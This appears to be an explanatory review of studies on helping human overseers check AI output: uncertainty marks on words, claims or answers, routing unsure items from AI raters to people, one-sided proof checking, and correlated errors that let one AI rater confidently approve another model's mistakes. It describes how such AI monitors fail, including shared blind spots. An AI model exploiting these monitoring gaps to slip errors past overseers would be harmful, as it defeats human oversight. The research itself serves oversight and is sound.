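Most tests of marks compare some marks with none, so they don't show whether an overseer should mark words, claims, sentences or whole answers. Two studies from 2026 come closer because they gave people scores for units of different sizes, but both also varied other things. In the first, finer scores did not make people more accurate, and one version led them to look things up less often. In the second, people with finer marks wasted almost none of their checks.

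### Medical questions with three kinds of score

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch. None of the participants worked in medicine. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and then gave their own. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. Participants could open the links under an answer or search the web.

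Everyone got the same AI answers, and 48 people saw each of four versions:

- no scores
- one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer, which the model itself had stated, drawn as a red bar
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage that also came from the model
- red shading on doubtful words, based on token probabilities, with a slider to set how doubtful a word had to be

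| Scores shown for | Accepted right AI answers | Accepted wrong AI answers | Own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. Word marks raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, but the table shows that acceptance rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

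These effects cancelled out only because half of the AI answers were wrong. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have been correct 84% of the time with word marks and 79% without. A test on mostly correct answers could therefore make word marks look helpful even if they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

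Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word marks reassure people, perhaps because most of the text has little shading, but they didn't test this. The rise in agreement may also be a fluke. The study compared three kinds of score with plain text on ten measures, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two of those 30 comparisons would look significant by chance.

The result for whole-answer scores is odd, because those scores contained useful information. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. If each of these wrong answers is paired with each of the right ones, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs. Yet people who saw the scores still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Some complained that they didn't understand where the percentages came from, or that the percentages didn't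 always match the quality of the answers.

The task also gave finer scores little chance to help. One of the wrong answers calls deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella. Its next two paragraphs explain how oestrogen makes blood more likely to clot. That is true, so the mistake is mainly in the word "common". Participants had to accept or reject one main claim, which suits a single score. An overseer most needs claim-level scores when looking for a few false statements among many true ones, and the task didn't require that.

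### Fewer searches with step scores

People who saw the step diagram checked less than people who saw no scores. They clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The paper reports these as shares of questions, but one of its margins of error for link clicks reaches 103%, so the link figures may be average numbers of clicks. Twelve people who saw the diagram said they hadn't verified the answers, compared with five who saw whole-answer scores and four who saw word marks. One of the twelve said the tool had already summarised all the key information.

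Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people will treat such a display as a replacement for outside checking. But the searches people skipped may have been the less useful ones. People with step scores searched on 15.7% of the questions the AI got right and 33.9% of those it got wrong. The second figure is almost the same as the overall rate for people without scores, so most of the skipped searches were probably on right answers. Some of the links were also broken or irrelevant to the question, so people may not have lost much by skipping them.

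People with scores searched less but didn't finish any faster, perhaps because they spent the extra time reading the diagram. They were also less sure of their own answers, with an average confidence of 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for people without scores. Both groups got about a third of the questions wrong, so the lower confidence was probably more realistic.

Relying on the diagram is most dangerous when the answer contains a confident error. The study can't show how often such an error would go unchecked, because the researchers chose questions with a spread of uncertainty and made sure the three kinds of score didn't obviously conflict.

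The comparison also can't show that the size of the unit caused any of these effects. Word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two kinds came from asking the model. One version used a bar, another a diagram and the third coloured text. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method and display in practice, and that forcing one design on all three would put some of them at a disadvantage. That is reasonable for a company choosing between three finished designs. But the diagram might have reduced searching even without percentages, because it made the argument look complete.

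### A short list compared with sentence labels

Mei and colleagues varied the scoring method much less when they compared U-Lens with simple labels that rated each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They asked people to imagine preparing background material for a group assignment to pass to a teammate. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote the texts.

U-Lens marked single words and phrases, sentences, longer passages, and places where parts of the text seemed to conflict. Each item on its list had a card with an explanation and a suggested way to check it. People had to make exactly five checks per text, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model.

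The table gives averages for five checks. The last row is calculated from the rows above it.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on text that contained an error | 3.25 | 4.87 |
| Checks on correct text | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Right verdicts | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Errors recognised as errors | 1.4 to 3.1 | 3.5 to 3.6 |

(These averages fit 16 people better than the 18 who took part. With 16, they come to two wasted checks out of 80 with U-Lens and 28 out of 80 with the labels.)

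People's verdicts were ten percentage points more accurate with U-Lens, but the difference could be due to chance. The study was too small to tell, since reliably detecting a gap that size would take roughly 340 checks with each version. Accuracy also understates the benefit of U-Lens, because confirming a true statement raises it as much as catching a false one. Nearly every check with U-Lens fell on an error, so nearly every right verdict was an error caught, while some of the right verdicts with the labels only confirmed correct text. If people judged true and false statements equally well, they caught about two errors per text with the labels and three and a half with U-Lens.

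People using U-Lens also saved about six and a half minutes per text. About two-thirds of the saving came after they had chosen how to check a statement, when each check took 2.65 minutes instead of 3.52. U-Lens therefore seems to have helped people look things up as well as choose what to check. Ten of the 18 said it helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page. One described a sentence about somebody's legal work that turned out to contain several separate points, including the city and the number of firms.

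### What else U-Lens changed

Smaller units probably explain only part of this. The sentence labels were at a disadvantage because the scoring method worked worst on sentences, with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.72 for words and phrases and 0.75 for longer passages. U-Lens used all three, so not all of its marks were finer than the sentence labels.

Checks of longer passages are also less likely to be counted as wasted, because a passage counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. In the data used to test the scores, 47% of passages contained an error, compared with 25% of sentences and 14% of words and phrases. Someone checking passages at random would therefore waste fewer checks than someone checking words at random, but would have more text to search each time.

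Even so, the scores alone don't easily explain why so few checks were wasted. The texts used to develop the scores had about 47 scored units each, and in the test data roughly one unit in five contained an error. With an overall AUROC of 0.73, only about half of the five most doubtful units in such a text would be wrong (assuming bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example). People using U-Lens did far better than that. The texts in the experiment may have contained more errors, because the researchers left out nearly flawless ones. The explanations may also have helped people reject poor suggestions before using a check on them.

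The order of the list seems to have mattered less than its length. On average, people opened ten of the marked items, and the first one they opened was ranked between fifth and sixth. They apparently looked through most of a short list in whatever order suited them, then chose five. With the labels, they inspected about twelve sentences on average, though the number varied widely between people. Only half of those sentences contained an error. Several participants said the labels marked too many sentences to show them where to start.

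### Text that the list leaves out

Six of the 18 participants worried that working from a list broke up their reading. One said her understanding of the text was fragmented and that she hadn't read the unmarked parts very carefully. Another felt he had handed over part of his thinking and might stop reading whole texts. But 13 participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were right, such as a person's birthplace.

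The experiment couldn't measure the harm from neglecting unmarked text, because it counted wasted checks but not missed errors. Suppose a text contains 15 errors and a list of 12 items covers ten of them. An overseer with time for five checks can use all five on real errors, and the five unlisted errors make no difference to her result. If she has time for 20 checks, the list runs out after 12, and she has to look for the other five errors in text she has barely read. A ranked list is therefore most useful when time is very short, and skimming the rest of the text does harm only when the overseer has time for more checks.

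Mei and colleagues suggest letting people switch between the list and a full reading, and telling them plainly what the system has and hasn't checked. An overseer could also read the whole text before opening the list, though that would use up some of the time the list saves.

### Changing only the size of the unit

Do and colleagues ran the fairest comparison of mark sizes so far, in two experiments that coloured either phrases or single terms. Both versions showed the same answer in the same colours, and the researchers assigned the scores by hand. A wrong term lowered the score of its whole phrase in the phrase version, but only its own score in the term version. In the first experiment, reported in 2024, 53% of participants preferred marks on phrases and 27% preferred marks on single words. But the researchers did not count the errors people found in either experiment. They also left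 out scores for the whole response, because programmers in an earlier study had found these unhelpful.

Kamei and colleagues compared three marked displays that differed only in the information attached to each mark. All three used the same detector and marked whole sentences. People took about 11% longer on answers they finished within the time limit when contradicted and unsupported sentences had separate colours instead of a single colour. Adding explanations produced no measurable gain, which is some reason to doubt that explanations alone produced the benefits of U-Lens, although people in that experiment could open the source documents directly. A similar experiment could keep the explanations fixed and vary the size of the marked unit.

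Language models seem to benefit from finer flags when they correct their own text. In *FactSelfCheck* (2025), a model revised its answers after receiving a list of suspected errors. The share of factual sentences rose from 23% to 31% when the list named individual facts, but only to 25% when it named whole sentences. Finer flags may also help human overseers, since a person who knows exactly which fact is in doubt has less to work out. But unlike a model, an overseer gets tired when working through a long list.

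Finer units can also make the evidence harder to use. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) tested how accurately models cite their sources. When each citation had to point to single sentences, two large models scored 0.40 and 0.39, while a much smaller one scored 0.54. With a coarser unit, the large models scored 0.68 and 0.69 and the small one 0.55. Short citations may also leave a reader looking for nine fragments scattered through a document, most of them irrelevant, although people usually defend such citations as easier to check. The paper leaves open whether finer citations help readers, and proposes measuring how often readers reach the right verdict and how long they take on each item.

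The same two measures would suit uncertainty marks. An experimenter could take one set of claim scores, show them by claim, by sentence and by whole answer in the same colours, and count the errors people find in an hour, including unmarked ones. The experimenter would have to choose between equal numbers of marks and equal amounts of marked text, because ten marked sentences cover much more text than ten marked words. In the code study, Vasconcelos and colleagues matched the amount of text. Matching the number of marks would make more sense for an overseer who can make only a fixed number of checks.

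### Checking less or checking better

The two main studies had different results partly because participants had different choices. In the medical study, people decided for themselves whether to check, so a display could make them check less. In the U-Lens study, everyone had to make five checks, so the display could change only what they checked. If people had been free to stop early, some might have accepted the explanations on the cards and looked up nothing.

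The opposite problem affects the medical study. Each answer had one main claim to judge, so there was hardly anything to choose between, and even a display that was excellent at directing checks could have helped only a little. When a text has dozens of possible errors and the reader can make only five checks, the number of errors found depends almost entirely on which claims the reader checks.

The two studies also presented token probabilities in different forms. In the medical study, each word's probability set its shade of red. Some participants found this useful for deciding where to look, while others called it "visual noise". U-Lens started from similar signals but used a formula that combined six measures, including the length of the passage and its most uncertain token. The researchers had tuned this formula on thousands of labelled examples. People then saw a short list with reasons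 and could ignore most of the text. The medical study therefore tested the use of raw token scores as much as it tested the use of small units.

For an organisation that employs overseers, the rules for checking may matter as much as how uncertainty is displayed. The organisation could require a fixed number of outside checks for each report and use fine-grained scores only to decide where most of them go. The scores could then no longer lead an overseer to skip checking altogether, though they could still lead her to miss an error in a claim marked as high-confidence.

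## Dividing the checking between AI raters and people

An organisation with more claims than its staff can check may use an AI rater, a model that judges whether another model's output is accurate. In confidence-based routing, the AI rater judges every claim, the organisation accepts the verdicts the rater is confident in, and people judge the rest. Confidence here means the rater's confidence in its own verdict, so a rater can be highly confident that a claim is false.

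The gain in accuracy over using the AI rater alone is

gain = s × (H − A)

where s is the share of items that go to people, and H and A are the accuracy of people and of the AI rater on those items. Routing therefore helps only if people do better than the rater where it is unsure. People who are less accurate overall can still meet this condition, provided that the rater's confidence is informative and its errors are concentrated among the items it is unsure about. If its confidence is uninformative, the items that go to people are no harder for the rater than any others, and handing them over will usually lower accuracy.

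### Routing in fact-checking

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations as evidence and reason its way to a verdict. It judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, leaving 33 on average. They used the most common verdict as the rating and the share of remaining attempts that agreed with it as the confidence. They also recruited 475 people online, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking, and collected about 5.5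 ratings per sentence.

People took over checking the 280 sentences on which the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less. The middle column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Rater | All 1,918 sentences | 1,638 confident ones | 280 unsure ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 92% | 60.5% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 82% | 71.3% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 92% | 71.3% |

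People were worse than the AI rater overall but 10.8 points better on the sentences it rated with low confidence. These made up 14.6% of the total, so having people rate them gained 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 points overall. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same data, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences. The exact cut-off wasn't critical, since a range of cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI rater alone.

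The AI rater made about 236 mistakes. People had no chance to correct about 125 of them, because they were on the 1,638 sentences where routing let the AI rater's verdict stand.

### What to show people while they check

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI rater could also help the people who took over its unsure cases. They recruited people from the same pool, including some who had taken part in the first experiment, and divided them into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. The table shows the average accuracy of single ratings on the 280 unsure sentences, which is lower than the accuracy of majority votes.

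| Shown to people | All 280 | AI rater right | AI rater wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgements | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

Search results with quoted evidence were the only form of assistance that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI rater's reasoning and judgements helped even more when it was right, but people relied on them too much and did much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

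People also over-relied on the AI rater when they saw only its overall judgement and confidence, even though the confidence on these sentences was never above 62%. Showing only the judgement also lowered accuracy on the AI rater's mistakes, but that difference could be due to chance. Offering a bonus for accurate work didn't reduce over-reliance on the display with reasoning and judgements.

One group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people working alone, perhaps because they ignored the long text. Every kind of assistance also slowed people down, so evidence improves each check but people can do fewer checks in the same time.

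In a further round with evidence, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the unsure sentences, which raised routing's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice rather than the evidence, because this round was open to people who had already practised the task. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were confident mistakes by the AI rater, which better human checks could not remove.

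With practice, unassisted people improved from 67.3% to 74.1% accuracy on the unsure sentences in a later round, and routing with their majority votes reached 90.3%. Showing them evidence brought no clear benefit (90.5%). The full display, with reasoning, judgements and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the unsure sentences to 70.0%. An organisation would therefore need to keep testing whether its assistance helps as its staff improve.

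These results support using confidence to choose what people check, but not showing it to them beside a verdict while they check. Routing by confidence raised accuracy both in the first experiment and after people had practised, while displaying the confidence never clearly helped. Much of the harm probably came from the verdict, because people in the ten-group experiment relied on the AI at least as heavily when the full display left out the confidence figure. A checking tool could use scores to order the overseer's list, show her passages from sources, and withhold the AI rater's verdict until she has reached her own. (An ordinary reader, who has no such list, may still need marks in the text.)

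The study divided the checking by sentence, and a sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was. The AI rater judged single claims before reaching its verdict on the sentence, but the researchers didn't route those claims separately. A person who received a doubtful sentence therefore still had to find the doubtful claim. Routing single claims might save that effort, but the rater's confidence might be less reliable for single claims than for whole sentences, and the study can't show which effect would be larger.

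### Tasks where routing gained little

Rishub Jain, one of the study's lead authors, later tested routing on other tasks with new colleagues in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The questions covered expert knowledge, long documents, facts on the web and deceptive behaviour. On 952 test questions, GPT-5 mini scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

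Both conditions for a gain were often missing. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, people working alone scored 28.4% on average, below the model's 37.7%.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose 3,957 items on which people and AI were more evenly matched. Committees of three people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human rating, routing each item to either people or the AI scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two, even though the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

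Sonnet's confidence was moderately informative about whether it was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73, but it doesn't predict whether people would be right. Deciding which items to send to people depends on both. People were right on only 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong.

When people saw three candidate answers from the model, with reasons, their accuracy on Sonnet's mistakes fell to 20.6%, though their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that the groups weren't set up to prove cause and effect, but the pattern matches the over-reliance in the DeepMind study. Overall accuracy is a poor test of assistance because an organisation that already has the AI's answers needs people mainly for the cases where those answers are wrong.

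### When expert reviewers are scarce

AI systems can write mathematical proofs faster than experts can review them, and on hard problems most of the attempts fail. Discarding a valid proof could lose a discovery, while passing a faulty one wastes some of an expert's time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the share of valid solutions that an AI checker may reject and, within that limit, try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. The checker's rejections are final, and experts review everything it passes.

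The number of reviews for each valid solution that experts find is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) ÷ [p(1 − L)]

where p is the share of solutions that are valid, R is the share of invalid solutions that the checker rejects, and L is the share of valid ones it wrongly rejects. Suppose one solution in 20 is valid and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. If it rejects 36% of the invalid solutions, experts need about 13.8 reviews per valid solution. If it rejects 58%, they need 9.4.

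The method, OSVerify, separates proposing errors from confirming them:

1. A model splits the solution into smaller and smaller parts. It looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full text in view.
2. A validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it invalidates the solution. It makes this judgement 16 times.
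3. The solution's score is the highest share of votes that any one proposed error received for being serious. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a cut-off.

The idea is that checking a specific suspicion is easier than judging a whole proof. The proposer can raise false alarms because the validator removes many of them. The table compares OSVerify with taking 16 votes on each whole solution. It shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. All the results use gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the researchers chose to simulate checking problems beyond the checker's ability.

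| Test set | Votes on whole solutions | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Across these three tests, OSVerify without the trained validator cut the number of invalid solutions experts would have to review by an average of 46%. Checking smaller parts of a proof helped, but most of the gain came from the first two rounds of splitting.

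Each test set had only 35 to 50 valid solutions, and the researchers set the cut-offs on the same solutions they tested. When they set a cut-off on separate Putnam solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and two of 50 valid ones. They counted the reviews saved but did not measure the time experts spent.

Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections. OSVerify was also the checker for an AI system that proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory connecting number theory and geometry. Experts also confirmed those proofs.

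An overseer checking an ordinary report has the opposite problem, because most claims are true and the danger is clearing a false one. She would need to limit the share of false claims that the AI rater clears, then have it clear as many true claims as it can within that limit. Separating proposed errors from confirmed ones could still help her, because each confirmed error comes with a location and a reason.

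### Shared blind spots

A common objection to AI raters is that they may make the same mistakes as the models they check. If both have learned the same misconception, the rater will confidently approve the error, and routing won't send it to a person.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which may partly explain the agreement, but shared errors still make one model less reliable as a check on another. More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

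Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters when two models judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept shares a and b of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both accept is

ab + r√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

Suppose two models check 100 false claims and each accepts 20. If their errors are independent, they accept four of the same claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they accept about nine of the same claims, so the second model catches only 11 of the first model's 20 mistakes instead of 16.

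Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors in tests with 15 open models. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal states, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues found that the models' own error rates mattered more, so choosing a more accurate rater may help more than choosing one from a different family.

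Sending cases that one AI rater is unsure about to another has the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a cheap classifier that graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts, and passed the cases it was unsure about to a language model. Even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. On one classifier's most confident errors, language models repeated its verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Routing between AI raters may therefore save money, but it does little to find confident errors.

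Giving an AI rater the source can help it find errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a chatbot that said the passages it had retrieved were not enough to determine the cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI rater that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

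On a larger test, three AI raters had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and sound items) of 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of rater, even though the raters' prices varied by a factor of 10 or more. In another test, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find nearly all the errors that the full source revealed. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for routing, in which an unsure rater first searches the web and the item goes to a person only if the rater is still unsure.

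Sources reduce blind spots but don't remove them. The rater in the DeepMind study searched the web for every sentence and still made about 125 confident mistakes.

Another reply is to rely on people, whose errors overlap less with a model's. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of about 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better of a human's answer and a model's would have given 78 to 79% accuracy, compared with 75% when choosing between the two models' answers. But people lose some of this advantage if they see the AI's answer first, and under routing they never see the AI rater's confident verdicts. An organisation can address both problems by having people spot-check a random sample of those confident verdicts, and by asking them to judge claims before seeing the AI rater's verdict.
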